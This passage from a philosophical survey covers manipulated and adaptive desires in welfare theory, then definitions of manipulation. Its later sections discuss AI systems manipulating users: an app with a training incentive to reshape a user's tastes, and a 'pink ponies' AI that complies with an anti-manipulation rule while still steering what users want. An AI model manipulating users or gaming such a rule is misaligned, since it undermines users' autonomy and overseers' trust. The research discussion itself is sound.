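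The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* includes the objection that Brandt confuses conditioning, a process of association, with deliberation. On this objection, he at best separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Whether a planted desire survives repeated reflection depends partly on how thoroughly someone conditioned the person to have it. A desire for a new detergent that comes from a jingle may not survive an afternoon's reflection, whereas a devotion that a sect has cultivated since infancy may survive any amount. Cognitive psychotherapy therefore fails to remove the desires that skilled manipulators plant, though it does remove those planted by clumsy ones.

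### Railton's informed adviser

Railton asked what a fully informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want, rather than simply what a person would want if fully informed. His example in *Moral Realism* (1986) is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie, who has the same desires but knows all about his body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

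The switch matters because knowing everything changes a person's needs. A fully informed Ruth would have no use for a violin manual, but she would want the actual Ruth to have one. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, reports that even leading critics of these theories regard the switch as a step in the right direction.

In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo counts Railton among those who judge welfare by the preferences people would have if they were perfectly rational, and raises two worries about this approach. The first is that a perfectly rational self may have such different interests that satisfying its preferences would leave the actual person indifferent, or even upset. Railton can partly answer this, because a good adviser knows what would leave her client indifferent and takes it into account. The second is harder to answer.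 Ruth might rationally prefer to suffer some harm in her sister's place, and an informed adviser who shares her love for her sister might want the same for her. Suffering the harm would satisfy this preference without making Ruth any better off.

The adviser could consistently tell Ruth to find another teacher and keep the ukulele. She knows about Ruth's history as well as her health, so she knows about the tea and may well be furious with the teacher. But she starts from Ruth's current desires, which include a love of strumming, and nothing she has learned shows that strumming is less delightful than Ruth supposes. She will advise Ruth to try to recover her old ambition only if she also has a strong aversion to living by desires that someone else has planted.

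We could give the adviser the desires Ruth had before she drank the tea. That adviser would probably want Ruth to go back to the violin. But then we would be discounting the new desire because of its history, rather than because of what full information reveals. We would still need to say which events in a person's past justify going back to their earlier desires and which are ordinary growing up.

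### Fumagalli's case for informed preferences

Both Brandt and Railton demand a great deal of information. Fumagalli thinks that what he calls ideal theories, which require complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning, require too much. He defends a more modest theory on which welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, those a person can form with accurate information and careful judgement about the options. Such preferences need only be reasonably well informed and reasonably consistent. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, for example, violates a common requirement of consistency.

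Fumagalli defends this theory against five objections. One, which he takes chiefly from the economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues, is that it presupposes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside each fallible person. If informed preferences are real attitudes, there is little evidence that people have them, and if they are merely hypothetical, it is unclear how they bear on the actual person's welfare. Fumagalli replies that we can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without positing an inner agent. He illustrates this with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which counts one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. If the person's choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, the method does not rank the options, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable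 mistake about them.

Another objection is that economists cannot reconstruct informed preferences from messy behaviour. Fumagalli answers that they often can. They can start with the choices a person makes consistently, track people's eyes to learn whether they noticed an option, or ask factual questions to check that they understood it. If the price a person would pay changes with the wording of an offer, economists can at least report a range. These methods would be of little use if a person's choices were inconsistent throughout, but he thinks that is rare.

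The other three objections are more abstract. Some critics say that a thing isn't good for people just because they would prefer it when informed, and that preferences are at most evidence of what is good for them. Fumagalli responds that it is hard to tell when preferences are good evidence without relying on some theory of welfare. Others complain that economists mean several things by "preference". He replies that different meanings may suit different purposes. Still others would replace preferences with the more fundamental desires from which people reason. He answers that desires can be just as vague, and that a desire may be where someone's deliberation starts without it following that the desire ought to stay as it is.

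None of these objections is about manipulation. Fumagalli mentions preferences that harm people as a result of adaptation, but as a standard criticism of theories that count every actual preference. His answer to the first objection also limits what he could say about such cases. He points out that the conditions of information and consistency do not require people to form their preferences "via any particular psychological process". He therefore doesn't need to assume an inner agent, but a well-informed, consistent preference then meets the conditions whether Ruth reached it by playing in a band or by drinking the tea.

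Bernheim and Rangel's method shows how little protection this gives. If the teacher has only half succeeded, Ruth may choose the ukulele when he is in the room and the violin when he isn't. Her choices then conflict, so neither instrument counts as unambiguously better for her. If he has succeeded completely, no trace of her old ambition remains to make her choices inconsistent. She picks the ukulele every time, and it counts as unambiguously better for her.

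### Changing the standards of reflection

So far the teacher has changed only what Ruth enjoys, but he could also change how she thinks about it. Suppose that over the same months he persuades her that ambition is vanity, that a good pupil trusts her teacher's judgement about her tastes, and that second thoughts are a sign of ingratitude. When she later learns about the tea, she reflects carefully and thanks him for it. She has the facts, and her reasoning contains no logical or scientific mistake.

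Full information might undo some of this. If the teacher backed up his lessons with a false claim, such as that ambitious musicians always end up miserable, Ruth would drop the lesson when she learned the truth. But facts cannot refute much of what people use to assess their desires, such as how far they trust authority, which regrets they take seriously, and how much they mind being made into somebody else's idea of a contented person. Two people who know the same things can disagree about all of these, so a manipulator who works on them leaves the person with no error to discover through reflection.

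One could ask Ruth to reflect on these standards too, but she would need further standards to do so, and the teacher may have altered those as well. Zinke's procedure has the same structure, since the manipulator alters the preferences that protect an ambition before altering the ambition. A more promising response is to require that Ruth assess her desires by the standards she would have had if the teacher had left her alone. This discredits her desire for the ukulele. But present reflection cannot establish whether she meets this requirement, because that depends on her history.

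### The fox and the grapes

The best-known theory about the history of desires comes from *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster. It begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and walks off. Elster uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who measure how well a society does by how far it satisfies people's wants. If the fox does not want the grapes, keeping them from him frustrates none of his wants. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Elster argues that it is strange to justify depriving the fox by appealing to a preference that the deprivation produced.

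The fable mixes a change in belief with a change in taste. Accurate information will correct the fox if he falsely believes that the grapes are sour. But if he has lost his taste for sweet grapes, information will not restore it, and only the history of his preference can explain what is wrong with that preference.

In Elster's account, an adaptive preference is formed by a causal process the person is unaware of. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit what is possible, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Both processes narrow the gap between what people want and what they can have by changing what they want. But a character planner knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox in the fable of the sour grapes would say he had only looked closely at the grapes. Elster thought one could often tell the two processes apart by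 their results. People who adapt unknowingly tend to disparage what they cannot have, while character planners tend to find more to like in what they can have.

Suppose Ruth's hands stiffen and she can no longer play the violin. If within a month she is telling friends that the violin is shrill and she never much liked it, she resembles the fox. If she instead admits that she loved it, decides that longing for it will spoil her old age, and starts learning to listen as attentively as she used to play, she is planning her character. By Elster's standard, we should distrust her new preference in the first case and respect it in the second, even if she ends up equally content in both.

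A natural check is to restore the lost option. If Ruth's hands recover and she takes up the violin again at once, her contempt for it was probably an effect of not being able to play. Elster likewise held that a want cannot be a product of necessity if the person is free to act otherwise. This check works well for cases like the fox who scorns the grapes he can't reach. It is much less informative in the case of Ruth and the tea, because her violin was available all along and the teacher never prevented her from playing it. Kate's desire for the red tree near the opera house is also not a response to a shortage of other trees. These planted desires pass a test for adaptation to limited options because they did not arise from such limits.

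Elster distinguished manipulation from adaptation for a related reason. An employer may benefit when workers resign themselves to low pay, but that does not show that the employer caused them to do so. They may have resigned themselves to it on their own, as the fox did to going without the grapes.

### People who want very little

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the problem to people in lasting deprivation. Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that such people often get through life by learning to take pleasure in small mercies and not to long for what they have no prospect of getting. He thought it would be a grave mistake to conclude that they are missing little. He often cited a health survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but only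 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Because the survey measured self-reported health, it is indirect evidence about desires, but it shows how much people can understate how badly off they are.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a village in southern India. They had been badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, yet apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme began to discuss their situation with them. Before the programme, a desire theorist would have found few frustrated desires about water among them.

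Excluding adaptive preferences would not correct that record. Suppose a woman in such a village wants a daily bowl of rice with strength 5, gets it, and has no desire for clean water. She scores +5 on the simple theory. If we discount her desire for rice because hardship led her to want no more than that, she scores 0, which absurdly implies that the rice does her no good. Neither score reflects her lack of clean water. To include it, we would have to add a desire she does not have and decide how strongly she would have wanted clean water if she had grown up expecting it.

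This makes Sen's complaint different from the complaint about Kate's pill. In Kate's case the theorist counts a satisfaction that seems worthless, while in the villager's case the theorist fails to count a loss. A test that excludes certain desires could in principle deal with Kate's case, but the villager's case requires a standard of comparison from outside her present desires.

Nussbaum provides one with her list of capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in political life. She also points out that adaptation is often harmless. As a child she wanted to be a great opera singer, and like most people she later adjusted her hopes to what she could do. She is not worse off for having adjusted. She thinks her case differs from the village's because the villagers stopped wanting something more important. A desire theorist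 can't easily use this answer, because it implies that clean water matters to a person whether or not she wants it.

### Sumner's autonomous endorsement

L. W. Sumner tried to solve the same problem without an objective list. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he rejects the desire theory and identifies welfare with authentic happiness. For Sumner, people are happy when they experience their lives as satisfying and endorse them, and their happiness is authentic if that endorsement is informed and autonomous. He added autonomy because oppression and indoctrination can shape the standards by which people judge their lives, and information alone would leave those standards in place.

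A desire theorist could adopt the condition and count only desires that people endorse autonomously. Unlike tests of information, the condition would rule out Ruth's desire in the case where she thanks her teacher for the tea, because he trained her to approve of whatever he did to her.

This condition, though, depends on a prior account of autonomy. If an endorsement is autonomous when the person would stand by it on further reflection, Ruth passes again. If it is autonomous only when no one else influenced the standards behind it, almost no one's endorsement qualifies, because everyone learned how to judge a life from other people. So the condition has to distinguish influences that undermine a person's capacity to assess her own life from those that gave her that capacity. Rosati's remark about a woman being "made to fit" her new desires expresses the same suspicion of hypnosis and indoctrination,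 but it doesn't make this distinction either.

Sumner handles doubtful cases sensibly. He treats people as the authorities on their own welfare unless there is reason to think that they are uninformed or that their standards are not their own. In those cases their reports lose their authority, but this doesn't show that their lives are going badly. If we distrust the altered Ruth's praise of the ukulele, we lose our best evidence about how she is doing, but strumming may still benefit her.

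### In defence of adapted desires

Some philosophers think that adaptive preferences are treated with too much suspicion. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences people would dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. People form preferences in response to their options all the time, and few could say how they came to like the town they live in or the work they do. Bruckner therefore judges an adaptive preference by the person's own appraisal of it. On his view, if Ruth drifted from playing to listening without noticing, but on reflection is glad to care about listening, her preference is a good guide to what she should pursue.

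This is a better treatment of ordinary life than Elster's. It would be harsh to tell someone that her fondness for her home town counts for nothing because she never planned it. But Bruckner defends these preferences by appealing to reflection again, so his account has the same weakness as other appeals to reflection. The Ruth who has learned to distrust second thoughts will reflect on her love of the ukulele and approve of it. Such approval is worth less when the process that produced the preference also shaped the person appraising it.

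Rosa Terlazzo separates questions that Elster and Bruckner tend to answer together. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), she argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change what people care about so deeply that the things they have adapted to become better for them than the things they once wanted. Their earlier selves may still have had good reason to avoid those experiences. So we may have reason both to prevent people from adapting and to protect the preferences of those who already have.

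Dietz cites her to support his claim that a book benefits a woman who has been hypnotised into wanting it. If they are right, it is a mistake to use a desire's origin to decide whether satisfying it is good for someone. Giving Ruth the tea was certainly wrong, and it may have been bad for her, judged by the desires she had when she loved the violin. But a ukulele may still be good for her now. A friend who refused to give her one because her desire for it doesn't count would be punishing her for what the teacher did.

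Protecting adapted preferences sometimes also protects the results of oppression, and the people who benefit from that oppression can appeal to the same argument. Terlazzo's two reasons can conflict in a family where a grandmother's contentment with her lot helps teach her granddaughter to expect no better.

Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), arguing that whether a preference is adaptive makes no difference in itself to its importance for a person's good. A plausible theory may well discount some adaptive preferences, but only for faults that other preferences can have too. To test this, imagine two women who accept a life of unpaid drudgery with equal conviction, one because she never had an alternative and the other after turning several down. Anyone who thinks both are badly off is objecting to the drudgery, while anyone who worries only about the first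 is probably thinking of what others denied her, which is a matter of justice rather than welfare. If their conviction really is the same, it is hard to say why only the second woman's life would reflect her own values.

### Advertising and the dependence effect

Economists argued about planted desires well before most of this literature existed, using advertising as their example. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the assumption that a rich country must keep producing more because people keep wanting more. He observed that production itself creates many of these wants, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and actively through advertising. He called this the dependence effect. In a later edition, he put total advertising spending in 1987 at about 110 billion dollars, though he acknowledged that not all of it went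 on creating wants.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or orange squash. It would be good to find him the goods that satisfy it. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy the passion only stirred them up, he might wonder whether the solution was "more goods or fewer demons".

Galbraith's objection in the demons example is that a single process creates a want and then satisfies it. He says outright that a bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origin need not weaken the case for satisfying a want. Suppose an advertisement gives someone a desire of strength 4 for a new breakfast cereal. The advertisement alone puts them at −4. If the cereal then brings them back to 0, the manufacturer has only repaired a loss that it caused. Galbraith concludes that welfare may be no greater at a higher level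 of production than at a lower one. This is the same scoring as in Fehige's antifrustrationism, applied to an economy. On the simple theory, the cereal takes the person to +4, so the manufacturer has benefited them by creating the want.

On either view, the cereal is good for a person who has already seen the advertisement. Galbraith criticizes the whole cycle of creating wants and satisfying them, but his argument gives no reason to think that each purchase is worthless to the buyer. He also argues that wants which advertisers can create cannot be very urgent, because a hungry man does not need to be told that he wants food. This shows at most that the want was not urgent before the campaign. A want can be urgent once it has been created, as with the drug in Parfit's example, which gives people extremely strong cravings they did not have before.

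The economist Friedrich Hayek replied a few years later in *The Non Sequitur of the “Dependence Effect”* (1961), arguing that nearly all wants depend on the society that satisfies them. Probably only the desires for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and schools set out to instil such tastes, sometimes employing writers to do it. If a want's dependence on production made it unimportant, literature would be unimportant too.

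This argument is decisive against discounting every desire that people learn from others. Whether it refutes Galbraith is less clear, because he had granted that a desire's origin alone proves nothing. He could say that novels are good for people in ways that don't depend on whether they wanted them, but then he would be judging novels by something other than satisfied desire.

Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He thought no producer could, because each is one influence among many, rivals pull the other way, and consumers still choose among all the offers. He believed that even someone exposed to pressure from only one producer would soon be influenced more by other people's example. These claims about markets hold only if the influences are numerous and independent. If one producer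 had persuaded the neighbours too, their example would reinforce the pressure.

Deliberate control does not obviously affect the value of satisfying a desire. A taste for a cereal is the same whether one company intended it or it came from the combined influence of a hundred companies and a neighbour. Control matters more to whether anyone is to blame and to whether consumers' choices can justify what a producer makes, because a company that determines what people want cannot defend its products by pointing out that people want them.

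### Heathwood's late-night gadget

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, asks only about welfare. He imagines that, after watching late-night infomercials, he wants nothing more than a vacuum-powered device for cutting hair. He has this desire only because of the marketing, and he asks whether getting the device would be good for him.

He says that buying something because of marketing often does not benefit the buyer, but for reasons that are not specific to marketing. In the version of the theory he defends there, a desire is satisfied only if the person still has it when they get what they wanted. A desire produced by a late-night infomercial has usually gone by the time the product arrives, so there is nothing left to satisfy. The purchase may also be bad for the buyer overall, as when he cannot afford it and has to give up things he wants more.

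But suppose the customer is glad to see the device and stays pleased with it. Heathwood then accepts that it makes the customer better off. He writes that a desire's having arisen through an objectionable process is "not on its own enough to make the desire itself defective". He presents this as the anti-paternalist answer, and it has some merit. Someone who told a delighted customer that his delight does him no good, because an advertiser caused it, would need to know a great deal about the customer's welfare that the customer does not.

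Heathwood also considers the reply that a brainwashed person doesn't "really" want what they were brainwashed to want, because the desire is inauthentic or conflicts with their true self. He can make sense of this only as the claim that the desire conflicts with many of the person's other desires. If so, the theory can already explain why satisfying the desire may leave the person worse off overall, since each desire frustrated as a result counts against their welfare.

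Heathwood's standard works when a planted desire conflicts with a person's older ones. When someone has altered most of a person's desires, it gives the reverse of the usual verdict. Imagine that the teacher has rebuilt nearly all of Ruth's tastes and values around the ukulele, but has overlooked a stubborn wish to play the violin. That wish now conflicts with almost everything else she wants, so the standard counts it as the inauthentic one. Heathwood could accept this, since he is concerned only with what would now be best for Ruth. Most people would say that the wish to play the violin is the only desire she has left that is her own, apparently because of where it came from.

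In the same essay, Heathwood points out that a theory of welfare implies nothing on its own about what anyone morally ought to do. He can therefore condemn the makers of the infomercial and still hold that the happy customer is better off. But if the customer is better off, the makers did not wrong him by lowering his welfare, so any objection to what they did has to be about the means they used.

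## How manipulation and preference engineering are defined

Preference manipulation means changing what someone wants by illegitimate means, and philosophers disagree about which means those are.

Most definitions of manipulation start from everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, by the philosopher Robert Noggle (2018, revised 2026), describes a man called Irving who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might now charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Noggle uses the term "global manipulation" for reprogramming all or most of a person's mind, for example by brainwashing her or engineering her brain directly. Global manipulation often comes up in debates about free will, but few philosophers have connected it with ordinary manipulation. An account that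 explains what is wrong with a guilt trip may therefore explain little about brainwashing. Irving also wants only one decision from Tonya, whereas the teacher who doctors Ruth's tea wants to change her tastes permanently.

### Bypassing or subverting reason

Manipulation seems to be neither coercion nor rational persuasion, so perhaps it works by bypassing a person's reasoning. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it. Noggle doubts that subliminal advertising works nearly that well, but if it did, few people would hesitate to call it manipulation. However, if manipulation must bypass reasoning entirely, Irving does not manipulate Tonya when he sulks until she gives in, because she thinks about his sulking and decides that giving in is less trouble.

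A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on someone's decisions as manipulation, which seems too broad. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If every non-rational influence does this, a man who wears a good suit to an interview is a manipulator, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what he is like. So is a health campaigner who shows pictures of diseased lungs to smokers who already know the risks. We could call some appeals to emotion rational, but we would then have to say which ones, and that is almost the same as asking which influences are manipulative.

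Massimo Renzo gave a more careful version in 2025. He thinks a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons to make her respond to them badly. This fits Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief and lets Othello reason his way to murder. Noggle asks which reasons Renzo has in mind, since moral reasons, reasons of self-interest and reasons as the person sees them can all differ. A desire theorist has a particular difficulty here. If Ruth's reasons of self-interest all come from what she wants, a teacher who changes her desires also changes those reasons, and she may respond well to the new ones.

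### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say that 90 per cent of patients survive it, knowing that fewer would agree if he said that 10 per cent die. The patient does not notice that the wording is influencing the decision. This secrecy is part of what makes manipulation objectionable, because people cannot consent to or resist an influence they don't know about.

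This definition has become popular in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

Nagging and guilt trips are obvious counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad has replied that the manipulator's real intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Some innocent influences also go unnoticed. Ruth may never realise how much her first teacher's choice of pieces shaped her taste. Susser and his colleagues can answer this, because they also require that the manipulator act intentionally and exploit a weakness in how the person makes decisions. Secrecy is then not enough by itself to make an influence manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*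 (2023) concludes that covertness is a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

### Trickery

In 1996, Noggle suggested that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's attitudes fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, a desire if it does not roughly fit the person's own beliefs about what she has reason to do, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. On this view, lying is one form of manipulation, and making someone feel guilty about something that is not her fault is another.

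A strength of this account is that it covers manipulation that uses only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about recent crashes, all of which really happened. The listener believes nothing false about the crashes but ends up more afraid of flying than the risk warrants.

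Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. On Noggle's account, they are the influencer's own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. Noggle's account implies that a sincere zealot does not manipulate anyone. Suppose that Ruth's teacher honestly believes that ambition is vanity and convinces her of it, so she stops wanting to play well. By his standards, her new belief is true and her new desire fits it. Other philosophers require the attitude to be faulty in fact, whatever the influencer thinks. Their view would count the zealot as a manipulator, but only if there is a fact about which ambitions are worth having.

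Emotional blackmail is a harder case because it need not involve trickery. Irving might truthfully warn Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she does what he wants.

### Pressure short of coercion

Emotional blackmail is the example that best supports the view that manipulation is a form of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential history of informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms. He could have refused, so the doctor did not coerce him. But Iago, a famous manipulator, puts no pressure on Othello. If manipulation required pressure, Iago would not have manipulated him. Most people who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

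Manipulation can be defined simply as either trickery or pressure, roughly as Joel Rudinow did in 1978. This doesn't explain why one word should cover both. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing a mistake. On his view, a person who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of weakness of will, choosing something against her own better judgement. This seems right about someone who gives in to the tenth request for a cigarette. But someone pressured by a friend may sensibly judge that keeping the friendship is worth changing her plans, and then it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

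Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, gives up on defining manipulation by necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating a machine. This resemblance comes in degrees, so on his view manipulation has no sharp boundary.

### Four cases

Four cases show how much the definitions differ. A teacher plays Bach to a bored pupil until she falls in love with music. An advertiser photographs an ordinary car beside beautiful people and makes no false claim about it. In Parfit's example, someone announces that he is about to inject a person with an addictive drug that will make her crave more of it, and then does it. A speaker who wants to stop someone from boarding a plane recites true reports of crashes.

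| Manipulation is… | Awakening a love of music | The car advertisement | The announced injection | The true crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses deliberation altogether | No | No, if viewers can still think about the car | Yes | No |
| Any non-rational influence on decisions or preferences | Yes, since Bach offers no argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, if fear does the work |
| Hidden influence | No, if the pupil can see what the teacher is doing | Only if viewers miss the effect of the association | No | The reports are open, though the motive may be hidden |
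| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | No, if the teacher thinks music is worth loving | Yes, if the advertiser thinks the association is a bad reason to want the car | Yes, if he thinks the person has no reason to want the drug | Yes, if the speaker thinks the fear is excessive |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No, unless it plays on a fear of being left out | Not at first, though the pain of going without later presses the person to continue | No |

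Most people would probably call the injection and the crash reports manipulation, but not the teaching, and would be unsure about the advertisement. The trickery account comes closest to matching these judgments. However, it judges an influence by the attitude it produces, so the teacher does not count as manipulating his pupil because music is worth loving or because he thinks it is. A desire theorist cannot easily say that music is worth loving for a pupil who does not yet care for it. On the simple theory, her only reasons to want it come from other things she wants.

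Another standard is the pupil's own wishes about how her tastes should change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences and use them to separate permissible changes from manipulation. Someone may be happy to pick up new tastes through learning or self-discipline but object to acquiring them through subliminal messages or an addiction. This standard permits the teaching and rules out the injection without ranking music above drugs. However, a manipulator can get around it by altering the wishes about change first, a weakness Zinke exploited with her preference adjustment machine. A bored seven-year-old pupil may also have no such wishes yet.

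### When the influencer is a machine

Carroll and colleagues study systems that manipulate people without being designed to. They describe this manipulation using four features (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find a difficulty with each.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what the system decides, what its decisions affect and what its training maximises. For example, if a practice app is rewarded for high ratings, its choice of exercises affects Ruth's tastes, and her tastes affect her later ratings, then a path runs from the app's choices through her tastes to its reward. The app therefore has an incentive to change her tastes. It may never act on this incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to discover that it can. A system could also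 manipulate someone without having an incentive to, since one with random settings could do so by chance, though this is unlikely.

Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this doesn't imply anything about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does. Henry Ashton proposes that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Researchers need to know how a system represents the world to check whether it foresees anything, and that representation is hard to extract from a language model's network. They could instead change what the system's actions do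 and watch how it adapts. If easy tunes stopped softening Ruth's ambition and the app found another way to soften it, the softening would look less like an accident.

There is no agreed test for intent, so a definition of manipulation that requires it is hard to apply. But leaving intent out makes the definition too broad. Many systems try random actions while learning, and one of these might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Calling that action manipulation seems wrong if the system never repeats it.

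A similar problem arises with people. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for a manipulator to want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Michael Klenk similarly defines manipulation by the influencer's disregard for whether a method gives people reasons to act, think or feel as the influencer wishes. This definition fits an optimiser, which selects whatever raises its score. But it may be too broad, because an app that chose exercises only to raise its ratings would count as manipulative even if all of them happened to teach Ruth to play. Another option is to trace the fault to designers who took too little care.

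Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows about it but doesn't agree is being coerced. A teenager's nagging would therefore not count as manipulation, because it is done openly. It is also unclear what a user must be unaware of for an influence to be covert. Few people know how a recommender system was trained or how it chooses what to show each user. If ignorance of either is enough, nearly everything the system does is covert.

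To call an influence harmful, we need to know what the person would have been like without it. If the baseline is what they were like before, every large change counts as harm, including becoming better informed. Any other baseline requires a judgement about which changes are acceptable. Some researchers avoid this judgement by classing all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, which is useful only because it influences them.

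### Counsel and confused ideas about free will

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that no better definition of manipulation exists. Byrnes works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He would like a highly capable AI to advise people without manipulating them, but he cannot find a principled difference between advice and manipulation.

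Byrnes's explanation starts with people's mistaken intuition that each person has a self whose wants drive its actions and have no causes of their own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back past Ahmed's will to Bob's, and conclude that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument. Wants actually have causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversation. Byrnes thinks that the better someone can predict how a person will respond to each possible influence, the less sense it makes to ask whether the resulting wants are the person's own. He adds that how people classify an influence depends largely on whether they approve of it. People who learn to influence others tend to call their own influence inspiration or leadership, and an AI might likewise classify whatever it does as helpful counsel.

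Byrnes then looks for a definition that does not rely on this picture. One option is that the AI should leave people's wants as they would be if it did nothing, but even plain facts change what people want. Another is that it should push people only towards what they would conclude after endless reflection in good conditions, but such reflection may not have a definite result, and Byrnes does not know how to train an AI to aim at it. The idea he likes best is that the AI should give people information without caring what they end up wanting. He rejects it because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, notice confusion and plan how to clear it up, and what people believe is closely connected to what they want.

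The appeal to free will is the weaker part of his case. One commenter on the post defined deception without mentioning free will. In the commenter's example, one party says things that predictably give another false beliefs, and the other acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This does not cover the injection or the crash reports, but it shows that at least one central kind of manipulation can exist even if no choice is uncaused. Philosophers who accept that all desires have causes can also distinguish between those causes. In a case from Alfred Mele, Ann is a naturally industrious graduate student, and a dean hypnotises the easy-going Beth into having the same psychology. Mele can say that the hypnosis bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life without supposing that Ann's industriousness had no cause.

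Byrnes's stronger point is that people's long-term goals are not settled. If there is no fact about what Ruth would ultimately want, there may be no fact about whether an adviser is leading her towards it or away from it. A defender can accept this and still insist that some cases are clear, such as the difference between brainwashing someone and telling them when their train leaves. Commenters also suggested relying on consent. People can agree to therapy or coaching, and they could tell an AI to report anything it does that they might consider manipulative, so that they can forbid it. Others pointed out that some people who consent to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

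One objection to this proposal involves an imaginary AI that favors pink ponies. It obeys an instruction never to use methods that its user would consider manipulative, but among the thousands of methods that remain, it picks whichever will leave the user wanting the most ponies. The user might approve of every conversation at the time, although anyone who understood the whole procedure beforehand would call it manipulation. A rough definition may therefore be good enough for judging salesmen and friends, but it is much less reliable against a system that searches for methods the definition only just permits.

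### Altering a being and designing one

Preference engineering is the deliberate design or alteration of a being's preferences, whether or not anyone has grounds to object. A man who goes running every morning until he enjoys it is engineering his own preferences. The teacher who doctors Ruth's tea is engineering Ruth's preferences, as would anyone who connected her to Zinke's machine. In all these cases, the person already exists and has desires, so it makes sense to ask whether the change frustrates any of them.

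A being created with its desires already in place had no earlier ambitions to lose and no higher-order preference against the design. An objection that depends on violating someone's preferences therefore does not apply, at least to the new being.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, relies on this difference. He asks whether it is permissible to build robots that match humans in intelligence and moral standing but want to do chores people dislike. He assumes that enslaving any person is wrong, whatever they are made of, but thinks these robots would not be slaves because they would not be working against their will. He also takes it to be plainly wrong to alter an existing person so that she wants to serve, and his defence covers only robots designed from scratch.

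He starts with the retriever, which people have bred to enjoy fetching. Making a retriever fetch is not cruel, and it would not obviously become cruel if the dog were cleverer but loved fetching just as much. A robot might similarly find the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find sex. People would find this taste mysterious, but a robot might be just as puzzled that people drink tea.

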